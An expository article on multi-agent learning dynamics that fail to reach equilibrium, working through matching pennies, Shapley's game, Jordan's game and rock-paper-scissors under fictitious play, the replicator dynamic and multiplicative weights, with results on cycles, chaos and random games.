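# Specifying acceptable behaviour for multi-agent systems that never settle into equilibrium

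## What does it mean for learning agents never to settle?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers whose choices affect one another's results, such as traders in a market, drivers choosing between two roads, or bidding programs in an online auction. If the members learn, each changes its behaviour in response to what has happened so far, and the others then respond to that change. Sometimes the changes shrink until the group settles into an equilibrium, which game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, has long treated as the main thing to study. But many groups of learners never settle. Their behaviour cycles or wanders without repeating, so anyone specifying what such a group may do has to describe which patterns of change are acceptable.

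### A game with two pennies

Matching pennies is a small game in which this happens. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 takes both, and if they differ, player 2 does. Formally, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a number (the payoff) for each player under every combination of actions. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

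| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each available action. Each player here has only two actions, so one number is enough to describe a mixed strategy. Player 1 shows heads with probability $p$, and player 2 with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff per round is then $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and player 2's is the negative of that.

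A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In matching pennies, no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because the losing player would gain by switching. The only equilibrium is $p = q = 1/2$, where each player chooses heads half the time. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, compare this to a penalty kick, where the goalkeeper can exploit a kicker who favours one side by diving that way. They add that a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to actions, can also describe a large population in which each member plays one fixed action and the probabilities are the shares of members playing each.

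The pair $(p, q)$ is the state of the system, and the unit square of all such pairs is its state space. On the edge of the square, at least one action has probability zero.

### Three learning rules

A learning rule says how a player changes its strategy in response to what has happened. Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, has each player count the opponent's past actions, treat the frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and play the best response. If $w(a)$ is the number of times the opponent has played action $a$, the estimated probability is

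$$P(a) = \frac{w(a)}{\sum_{a'} w(a')}.$$

In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example, player 1 starts as if it had seen player 2 show heads 1.5 times and tails 2 times. It therefore estimates the probability of tails at 2/3.5, about 0.57, and shows tails to match. Player 2 starts with counts of 2 heads and 1.5 tails for player 1, so it expects heads and shows tails to differ. Player 1 wins the round. Player 2's counts are now 2 heads and 2.5 tails, so it expects tails and switches to heads. Over the first seven rounds player 1 shows T, T, T, H, H, H, H and player 2 shows T, H, H, H, H, H, T, and both continue to switch forever.

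The replicator dynamic comes from evolutionary biology and runs in continuous time. An action's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average:

$$\frac{dx_{ij}}{dt} = x_{ij}\,\big[u_i(j, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the probability that player $i$ plays action $j$, $u_i(j, x_{-i})$ is that action's payoff against the others' current strategies, and $u_i(x)$ is player $i$'s average payoff. If $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.7$, heads earns player 1 a payoff of 0.4 and player 1's average is 0.08, so $p$ rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192. Player 2 earns −0.2 from heads and −0.08 on average, so $q$ falls at a rate of 0.084.

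Multiplicative weights is the step-by-step counterpart. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of its payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$x_{ij}(t+1) = \frac{x_{ij}(t)\,e^{\varepsilon u_i(j, x_{-i}(t))}}{\sum_k x_{ik}(t)\,e^{\varepsilon u_i(k, x_{-i}(t))}}.$$

The step size $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly a player reacts. From the same start with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, player 1 multiplies 0.6 by $e^{0.1}$ and 0.4 by $e^{-0.1}$, which after rescaling gives $p \approx 0.647$. The same calculation for player 2 gives $q \approx 0.679$. Following the replicator dynamic for 0.25 units of time gives nearly the same result, but the small difference matters a great deal.

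### Four kinds of long run

The simplest outcome for a learning system is to reach a rest point, a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged. A rest point need not be an equilibrium. The replicator dynamic cannot introduce an action whose share is zero, so "both always show heads" is a rest point of matching pennies even though player 2 loses every round. It is unstable because any share of tails in player 2's strategy, however small, will grow. A rest point is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate asymptotic stability with the anti-coordination game, where two players earn 1 each if their actions differ and nothing if they agree. When one population plays this game against itself, the rarer action earns more than average, so the shares return to half and half.

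In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic is $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)(2q-1)$ and $dq/dt = 2q(1-q)(1-2p)$, which keeps the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ constant. Starting from $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.7$, the product is 0.0504. The states with that value form a closed orbit around the equilibrium, on which $p$ and $q$ each swing between 0.28 and 0.72. Other orbits lie just inside and just outside it, so a small push moves the system permanently to a neighbouring orbit. In zero-sum games with more actions, the path may not close exactly. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that for a broad family of rules almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, provided the game has an equilibrium that uses every action. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, showed that this condition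 is also necessary for the replicator dynamic in zero-sum evolutionary games, because some strategies die out without such an equilibrium.

A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths near it. If it is stable, nearby paths approach it, so the system returns to the cycle after a small disturbance. The classic example occurs in Shapley's game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors.

An invariant set is a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. An attractor is a set that the system approaches from all nearby starting points and then does not leave. In matching pennies, the filled-in loop, which contains every state whose product is at least 0.0504, is an invariant set under the replicator dynamic. It is not an attractor, because a path that starts just outside never gets closer to it. A stable cycle is not always an attractor either. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026),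 in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, note that most stable cycles of the replicator dynamic attract paths from a region where every action is in use, but may not attract paths on the edge of the state space.

Chaos is bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study it in a very simple setting, where a population uses multiplicative weights to choose between two options that get worse as more people pick them. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a related result for zero-sum games, including matching pennies. They measure chaos by the time it takes a gap of size $\delta$ between two starting points to exceed $2\delta$, and find that under multiplicative weights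 this time is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their gap is between the players' running payoff totals, which have no upper limit, so this is chaos in a somewhat looser sense than the bounded kind defined above.

In matching pennies, the probabilities themselves drift towards the edge. The single step of multiplicative weights above took the product from 0.0504 to about 0.0498, which puts the system on a slightly larger loop. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that these small losses always accumulate if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action and play starts anywhere else. For any positive floor, there is then a time after which at least one probability is always below it, though not necessarily the same one each time. A smaller constant step only delays this. Bailey and Piliouras (2018),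 in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently found the same movement away from equilibrium. Cheung also showed that the system does not come to rest at the edge if the game has two players and no other equilibrium, and the step is small enough. Instead, at least two of the probabilities keep collapsing towards zero and recovering. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, every share stays above a positive floor in these games, a property called permanence.

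### The path and its average

Average play can converge even when play itself never settles. Under the replicator dynamic in matching pennies, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ changes at the rate $2(2q-1)$. Since $p$ returns to its starting value after each lap, the total change is zero, so $q$ must average 1/2 over the lap. The same argument works for $p$, and player 1's average payoff is zero, as at the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves a corresponding theorem for a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs change over time. The system never equilibrates, but average play and average payoff converge to their equilibrium values.

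The time average is the mean of a quantity over a long run, and the choice of quantity matters. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if the average state converges to a rest point, then the long-run average of any quantity linear in the state equals its value at that point. For a convex quantity, one that penalises extremes, the average can be higher. For example, the squared distance of $p$ from 1/2 is zero at the equilibrium but positive on average around any loop.

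Players can also earn less than the equilibrium payoff even when their action frequencies converge to equilibrium. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give an example in which two players use fictitious play in the anti-coordination game, both starting with counts of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Both play B, then both play A, and they continue to alternate in step. Each player's frequencies approach half and half, an equilibrium worth 0.5 a round to each of them, but they earn nothing in any round.

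Regret is the usual way to score a single learner over a long run. It measures how much better the player would have done in hindsight with the best fixed action, per round:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\max_j \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_i(j, x_{-i}(t)) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_i(x(t))\right].$$

In the seven rounds of fictitious play above, player 1 won four and lost three, for a total of 1. Showing heads every time would have earned 3, so its regret is 2/7 per round. A learning rule is "no-regret" if this figure tends to zero whatever the others do. We can infer little from low regret about how the group moves, because convergent, recurrent and even chaotic systems can have equally strong regret guarantees, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues observe.

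### What an equilibrium guarantee promises

The usual guarantee about a system of learners has two parts.

1. Convergence: from every starting state in some stated range, the system approaches a particular point.
2. Acceptability: behaviour at that point, and close to it, meets the requirement.

If learning agents converge to an equilibrium and that equilibrium is acceptable, the system behaves acceptably from some point onwards. Without convergence, the equilibrium is still acceptable, but the system may never be in it.

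Suppose the requirement in matching pennies is that no action's probability may fall below 0.3. The equilibrium meets this requirement because every probability is 0.5. Under the replicator dynamic, play that starts at $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.7$ follows a loop that reaches 0.28, so it breaches the requirement on every lap. Play that starts at $p = q = 0.6$ follows a smaller loop between 0.36 and 0.64, so it never breaches the requirement, even though it never settles. Under multiplicative weights, both starts eventually lead to probabilities below any positive floor. The equilibrium is the same in all these cases, so checking it does not show which ones breach the requirement.

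One common repair keeps the two-step argument but uses average play in place of the state. As Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe it, the analyst first shows that the frequencies of no-regret play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria (joint distributions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one action), then proves something good about every member of that set. This can give a real guarantee, but only about averages. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes that voters on all sides dislike. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) suggests that such swings are normal for multiplicative weights, since in almost all two-player zero-sum games play does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium.

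Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that, after seven decades of attempts, nobody knows a learning rule that players can compute efficiently at each step and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every start, so designers can't yet simply require agents to use one.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the learning is for. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (a 2006 draft, published in 2007), Shoham, Powers and Grenager complained that researchers kept proving convergence to equilibrium without explaining why it was the right standard. They distinguished five purposes, including computing equilibria, describing how people learn, and designing an agent that earns a high reward among other learners. For designing such an agent, they wrote, convergence to an equilibrium "is not a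 goal in and of itself".

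## Why do Shapley's game and rock-paper-scissors keep learners moving?

Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play, the players' average choices converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Miyasawa extended the result in 1961 to two-player games with two actions each, and some theorists conjectured that it held in all games. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* disproved the conjecture in 1964 with a two-player game in which each player has three actions.

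### Six steps round Shapley's game

In Shapley's game, player 1 wants to match player 2's action, while player 2 wants to be one action ahead of player 1, where B comes after A, C after B, and A after C. Each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
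| Player 1 plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Shapley thought a game needs elements of both coordination and competition to keep fictitious play from converging. These players compete because they can never both succeed, but they also both want to avoid the three combinations where neither earns anything.

Suppose both play A. Player 1 is content, but player 2 would do better with B. Once player 2 has moved to B, player 1 wants to follow, and once player 1 has followed, player 2 wants to move on to C. The best responses therefore lead round six pairs of actions and back to the start:

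$$(A,A) \to (A,B) \to (B,B) \to (B,C) \to (C,C) \to (C,A) \to (A,A).$$

At every pair exactly one player gains by switching, so there is nowhere on the circuit to stop.

### Why the averages never converge

Under fictitious play, the players respond to the whole history, so they stay at each pair of actions for a run of rounds before one of them switches. Suppose they start at (A,A) with no history and switch whenever another action becomes as good as the current one. The first thirteen runs then last 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 22, 32, 47, 69 and 101 rounds.

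The run of 15 shows why the runs get longer. Player 1 wants to match, so it plays whichever action player 2 has played most often. Just before the run of 10, player 2 has played A 8 times, B 3 times and C 8 times, and player 1 switches to A. Player 2 plays A for 10 more rounds, bringing its count for A to 18, and then changes to B. Player 1 does not switch to B until the count for B also reaches 18, which takes 15 rounds. Ten of those rounds make up for the run of A, and the other five close the gap between A and B that existed before it.

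The same reasoning applies to player 2. After the first few runs, each run is as long as the previous run plus the one two before that:

$$n_k = n_{k-1} + n_{k-3}.$$

The run lengths therefore grow by a factor that approaches $\theta \approx 1.466$, the solution of $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$. A lap has six runs, so each run is eventually about $\theta^6 \approx 9.9$ times as long as the same run one lap earlier, the rate Shapley reported.

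This growth stops the averages from converging. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all rounds played so far, however long the game has lasted. So each run moves the averages as far as the corresponding run did on the previous lap.

Shapley's proof covers a whole class of payoffs. Let $a_i > b_i > c_i$ be player 1's best, middle and worst payoffs when player 2 plays action $i$, and let $\alpha_i > \beta_i > \gamma_i$ be player 2's payoffs when player 1 plays $i$. During a run of (A,A), action B falls behind action A by $a_A - c_A$ per round in player 1's reckoning. During the next run, (A,B), it catches up by only $a_B - b_B$ per round. If the first run lasts $r$ rounds, the second must last at least $r\,(a_A - c_A)/(a_B - b_B)$. Multiplying the six inequalities for one lap gives

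$$r_{\text{next lap}} \;\ge\; r \prod_{i} \frac{(a_i - c_i)(\alpha_i - \gamma_i)}{(a_i - b_i)(\alpha_i - \beta_i)}.$$

Every factor in the product is greater than one, so the runs grow at least exponentially under any tie-breaking rule. In the table above, however, the middle and worst payoffs are both zero. The product is then exactly 1, and showing that the runs grow requires the finer calculation.

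### The Shapley polygon

While the players repeat one pair of actions, the frequencies of their actions move in a straight line towards that pair, and the path bends when either player switches. Shapley found that this path approaches a fixed hexagon with a corner at each switch. At the corner where player 1 switches from A to B, it has played A in 59% of all rounds, C in 28% and B in 13%. Player 2 has played A and B in 41% each and C in 19%. Every action's frequency keeps moving between 13% and 59%.

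Such a path is now known as a Shapley polygon. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, define it as a closed orbit, with straight sides, of the best-response dynamic

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = BR(x) - x,$$

where $BR(x)$ is the best response to the state $x$. This is a continuous-time version of fictitious play. Ordinary fictitious play follows the same route ever more slowly, because one new round changes an average over $t$ rounds by only about $1/t$.

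Matching pennies also has a circuit of best responses, but its averages converge because the circuit has only four steps. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that in the continuous-time version of a four-step cycle, the payoff differences return to their old values after each lap, so every lap takes the same amount of time. Each lap is therefore a smaller share of the history than the one before, and the averages converge. They also cite a 1998 proof by Krishna and Sjöström that the averages do not converge on any longer cycle in a two-player game with an equilibrium that uses every action.

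The replicator dynamic also fails to settle in Shapley's game. Near the six-step circuit, a path moves along the edges of the state space from one pair of actions to the next. It slows near each pair, for longer on every lap. Mathematicians call such a circuit of rest points and connecting paths a heteroclinic cycle. The shares of unused actions fall closer to zero with each lap, so they have no positive lower bound.

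Averaged over time, this motion follows the same pattern as fictitious play. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved that the time averages of the replicator dynamic approach the Shapley polygon in this game. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, later established the general link between the two rules rigorously.

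### Jordan's game

In 1993 the economist J. S. Jordan found an even smaller example, with three players who each have two actions. As *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (2024) describes it, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If all three show heads, only the third player wants to change. The best responses then go round six of the eight possible outcomes:

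$$HHH \to HHT \to HTT \to TTT \to TTH \to THH \to HHH.$$

In the other two outcomes, HTH and THT, all three players want to change. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, but fictitious play converges to the six-step cycle.

In 2011 Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, studied a generalisation, apparently without knowing of Jordan's paper. Each player wants to differ from the player before it in a ring of three. Showing heads against tails earns 1, and showing tails against heads earns $M$, which is at least 1. With $M = 1$ this is Jordan's game under other labels. If $x_i$ is the probability that player $i$ shows heads, the replicator dynamic is

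$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i(1 - x_i)\big(1 - (M+1)\,x_{i-1}\big),$$

and the equilibrium has every $x_i$ equal to $1/(M+1)$.

To see why the equilibrium is unstable, let $d_i$ be a small gap between $x_i$ and its equilibrium value. To a first approximation,

$$\frac{dd_i}{dt} = -\frac{M}{M+1}\, d_{i-1}.$$

Each player corrects for its neighbour's gap instead of its own. If the three gaps are equal, this makes no difference and they all shrink. If they add up to zero, the corrections don't match the players' own gaps, and the gaps rotate around the ring while growing at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2} M/(M+1)$. At almost any starting point, the gaps have a component that adds up to zero, so almost every path moves away from equilibrium.

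Kleinberg and colleagues traced where these paths go when $M$ is 7 or more. The players' total payoff rises while it is at or below its equilibrium level. Once it is above that level, the product of the three terms $x_i^M(1-x_i)$ falls, which pushes the state towards the faces of the cube of possible strategies. Every path that starts with all actions in use approaches the six-step cycle, where the players earn more than at the equilibrium, unless the three probabilities are equal at the start.

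As in Shapley's game, the pauses on this cycle get longer without limit. The learning rules in *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* add a small "mutation" term that keeps every action in use. In simulations of Jordan's game, these rules appear to settle into a periodic motion inside the cube, and this motion gets closer to the boundary as the mutation term gets weaker.

### Closed loops in rock-paper-scissors

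Neither Shapley's game nor Jordan's is zero-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win earns 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie earns nothing, and the replicator dynamic then behaves differently. Take a single large population whose members play one another in random pairs. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the shares playing rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its payoff is $z - y$. The average payoff is zero because every win is someone else's loss. The replicator dynamic is therefore

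$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(z-y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(x-z), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = z(y-x).$$

The growth rate of the product $xyz$ is the sum of the three shares' growth rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(xyz) = (z-y) + (x-z) + (y-x) = 0.$$

The product of the three shares never changes. It is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and each smaller positive value defines a closed loop around that point. The loop has no rest point, so the population goes round it repeatedly. Paper spreads when rock is common, scissors spread when paper is common, and rock spreads when scissors are common. If the population starts with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the product is 0.03, and each share swings between about 18% and 52% for ever.

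### Why zero-sum play returns to its start

If two separate players play rock-paper-scissors, describing their state takes four numbers, two for each mixed strategy. There is still a conserved quantity, but it only confines the path to a three-dimensional surface, where the path need not form a closed loop. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that almost every path still keeps coming back close to its start, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

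The proof tracks each action's score, the total payoff it would have earned so far. Under the replicator dynamic, the differences between a player's scores determine its mixed strategy. How fast those scores change depends only on the other players' strategies. As a result, a block of nearby starting points in the space of score differences may stretch and bend over time, but its volume stays the same.

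The next step is to show that the block can't escape to infinity. If $x^*$ is an equilibrium that uses every action, the conserved quantity for the replicator dynamic is equivalent to the product

$$\prod_{i,j} x_{ij}^{\,x^*_{ij}}.$$

In matching pennies, this product is the square root of $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$. For two players of rock-paper-scissors, it is the cube root of the product of all six shares. Its logarithm changes at a rate equal to the total the players would earn if each switched alone to its equilibrium strategy, minus the total they earn now. In a zero-sum game, the players' current total is zero. The total from switching is also zero, because an equilibrium strategy that leaves the opponent indifferent between all its actions earns the same payoff whatever the opponent does. The product therefore stays constant, which keeps the score differences bounded.

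Recurrence then follows from a theorem of Henri Poincaré. If a block of points keeps the same volume as it moves indefinitely inside a region of finite volume, it must eventually overlap one of its earlier positions. Tracing the overlap back in time shows that some of the points have returned to the block where they started. This holds for blocks of any size, so almost every point returns arbitrarily close to its starting position.

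Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended the theorem to networks in which each linked pair of players has its own zero-sum game. They also showed that in two-player games where no equilibrium uses every action, the actions that no equilibrium uses die out, and play keeps moving among the others. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always takes the same action.

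The volume argument also applies outside zero-sum games and explains why the pauses in Shapley's game keep growing. A stable cycle pulls nearby paths together, which makes a block of starting points thinner. Because the block's volume stays constant, it must stretch in another direction. Biggar and Papadimitriou use this to prove that on any stable cycle of this kind, the running scores eventually grow by a factor greater than one per lap.

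### Changing the value of a win

The closed loops of rock-paper-scissors depend on an exact balance between wins and losses. Let a win earn $w$ and a loss cost $\ell$, again within a single population. Rock's payoff becomes $wz - \ell y$, and the average payoff is $(w - \ell)(xy + yz + zx)$. The same calculation as before now gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(xyz) = \frac{w - \ell}{2}\,\big[(x-y)^2 + (y-z)^2 + (z-x)^2\big].$$

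The bracket is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. If the payoff for a win is larger than the penalty for a loss, the product rises towards its maximum and the population spirals in to equal shares. If the penalty is larger, the product falls and the population spirals out towards the edge. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the product grows at 7% per unit of time when $w = 2$ and $\ell = 1$, and shrinks at the same rate when $w = 1$ and $\ell = 2$.

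The outcome of the best-response dynamic depends on the payoffs in nearly the same way, according to *Periodic Attractor in the RPS Game*. The dynamic converges to the equilibrium if a win gains at least as much as a loss takes away, and otherwise approaches a Shapley polygon with three corners. In the zero-sum case, where the two amounts are equal, the best-response dynamic therefore converges while the replicator dynamic cycles.

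Benaïm and colleagues compare two payoff tables that look much alike. In the first, wins earn 2 or 3 and losses cost 1, and fictitious play converges to an equilibrium with 41% rock, 31% paper and 28% scissors. In the second, wins earn 1 and losses cost 2 or 3. The equilibrium is similar, with 28% rock, 31% paper and 41% scissors, but fictitious play approaches a triangle with these corners:

| Corner | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
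|---|---|---|---|
| Paper becomes the best response | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Scissors become the best response | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| Rock becomes the best response | 8% | 23% | 69% |

Everyone plays paper from the first corner to the second. The other two actions fall from 90% of the history to 33%, so the history has to become 2.7 times as long. It grows by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3 along the remaining two sides, so a full lap makes it 18 times as long.

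This slowing down comes from giving every past round equal weight. Benaïm and colleagues show that if players give more weight to recent rounds, their beliefs cycle near the triangle at a steady speed and average play does converge. If they discount the past only slightly, the average approaches 29% rock, 34% paper and 37% scissors. That is close enough to the equilibrium that an experimenter who looks only at averages could wrongly conclude that play has settled there.

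The inward spiral of the replicator dynamic also depends on a single population playing against itself. With separate players, the dynamic preserves volume in the space of score differences, whatever the payoffs. An equilibrium that uses every action then cannot attract all nearby paths, because that would shrink the volume of a set of starting points to zero. Raising the value of a win therefore does not make two separate replicator learners converge to the mixed equilibrium from all nearby starting points.

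### Learning in steps

Programs that learn do so in steps, and under multiplicative weights the conserved product shrinks here as it does in matching pennies. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the rule updates the share playing rock by

$$x' = \frac{x\,e^{\varepsilon(z-y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = x\,e^{\varepsilon(z-y)} + y\,e^{\varepsilon(x-z)} + z\,e^{\varepsilon(y-x)},$$

and the other two shares in the same way. When the three new shares are multiplied together, the exponentials cancel and leave

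$$x'y'z' = \frac{xyz}{Z^3}.$$

$Z$ is the population average of the exponential of $\varepsilon$ times the payoff. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, and the average payoff here is zero, so $Z$ is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all three actions have the same payoff, which happens only at the equilibrium. From any other starting point that uses all three actions, the product therefore falls at every step and tends to zero, so the population spirals outwards towards the edge.

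The drift is slow at first. From shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, one step with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ lowers the product from 0.03 to about 0.0299. Halving the step size roughly quarters the loss per step but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same time, so the drift per unit of time only halves. A check of the differential equation would show that a minimum share of 15% holds forever from this start, but the algorithm would eventually violate it.

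Best-response learning has a similar problem. In the discrete version that Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) study, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population switches to the best response at each step. The continuous dynamic converges in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, but with a fixed $\varepsilon$ the population can't settle at equal shares, because if the switchers all choose the same best response, they move it away again. The discrete dynamic has periodic orbits instead.

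Even an equilibrium that attracts every nearby path in continuous time can become unstable. Return to a single population in which a win is worth more than a loss costs. Under multiplicative weights, the payoffs pull the state inwards by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the discrete steps push it outwards by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Near the equilibrium, the inward pull is stronger only if

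$$\varepsilon < \frac{3(w - \ell)}{w^2 + w\ell + \ell^2}.$$

With $w = 2$ and $\ell = 1$, the limit is about 0.43, so a step size of 0.25 is safe. With $w = 1.1$ and $\ell = 1$, the limit is about 0.09. The replicator dynamic still converges with those payoffs, but multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.25 moves away from the equilibrium. A proof of convergence for the differential equation therefore applies to the program only if it includes a bound on the step size, and that bound shrinks towards zero as the game approaches zero-sum.

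## How common is failure to converge, and can a better learning rule cure it?

Theorists study Shapley's game and rock-paper-scissors because learners cycle in them, so these games can't show how common failure to converge is. Researchers have estimated this by simulating learning in games with altered or random payoffs. Learners usually settle if their interests agree or if the game has very few actions. They rarely settle under most learning rules tried so far if they have many actions and opposed interests.

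### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) changes only the payoff for a tie in rock-paper-scissors. When the players tie, player 1 gains $\tau$ and player 2 loses $\tau$, so the game stays zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still for both players to play the three moves equally often. Both players follow the replicator dynamic. In the starting points below, player 2 plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, while player 1 plays 50% rock and a small share of paper that varies from run to run.

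To detect chaos, they estimated each path's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny gap between two starting points grows. A clearly positive value indicates chaos.

| Player 1's initial share of paper | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 0.25$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
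| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the ordinary game all motion is regular, and the values of 0.001 are numerical error. With the altered tie, only some starts lead to chaos. At a rate of 0.049, a gap between two paths grows about 18,000-fold in 200 units of time. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind a given start will follow. The average payoff on every path still equals the equilibrium payoff, although payoffs vary more from round to round.

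Sato and colleagues argued that chaos may outlast regular cycles among clever players. If one player's strategy moves in a regular cycle, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit the pattern, and the cycle won't last. Chaotic play is much harder to forecast. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos.

Other small changes to a game also produce chaos. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) finds it in simulations of the replicator dynamic when three players each play ordinary rock-paper-scissors against both of the others. Two players with two actions each can't behave chaotically under a continuous-time rule that depends only on their current strategies, because paths in a two-dimensional state space can't cross. This restriction doesn't apply to rules that update in discrete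 steps, and *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports possible chaos in two-player, two-action games if the players switch actions readily enough.

### Random games

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) drew random payoffs for two-player games with 50 actions per player, controlling the correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs. At $\Gamma = -1$ the game is zero-sum, at 0 the payoffs are unrelated, and at 1 the players always earn the same.

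Their players used a version of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists fit to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action $i$:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + u_i(t), \qquad x_i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}.$$

Here $u_i(t)$ is the payoff action $i$ would get against the opponent's current mixed strategy, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the old score that the player forgets at each step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the player favours actions with high scores. If $\alpha = 0$, the rule is multiplicative weights with step size $\beta$.

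Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, describe three regimes in these two-player games:

| Payoffs | Memory | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | Short | One stable fixed point |
| Less strongly opposed | Long | Limit cycles or chaos |
| Positively correlated | Long | Many stable fixed points |

In the chaotic regime, the probability that a player uses an action can fall as low as $10^{-72}$, yet the player may later use that action often for a short time. Payoffs also alternate between quiet periods and bursts of rapid change. The players' strategies can vary in so many independent ways that an opponent could never collect enough data to forecast them. Galla and Farmer therefore conjectured that some games cannot be learned by any algorithm, though their simulations covered only one family of learning rules.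 They also noted that the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted to human players lie near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used games with few actions.

Short memory helps learners to settle, but not necessarily at a Nash equilibrium. At a fixed point the scores no longer change, so $Q_i = u_i/\alpha$ and the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{(\beta/\alpha)u_i}$. If $\alpha = \beta$ and a player has two actions that earn 1 and 0, the player will choose the worse action 27% of the time. Faster forgetting brings the probabilities closer to equal, whatever the payoffs are.

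Sanders and colleagues extended the study to $p$ players. For games with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, they calculated that play settles at a single stable fixed point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where they measure $\beta$ in units that depend on the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 2.3 for three and 4.9 for ten. When payoffs are negatively correlated, the threshold approaches the same formula as the number of players grows. So if the players' memory stays fixed, adding enough players eventually makes the fixed point unstable. Even zero-sum games, which are stable for two players with any memory loss at all, become chaotic over a range of $\alpha/\beta$ once there are three or more.

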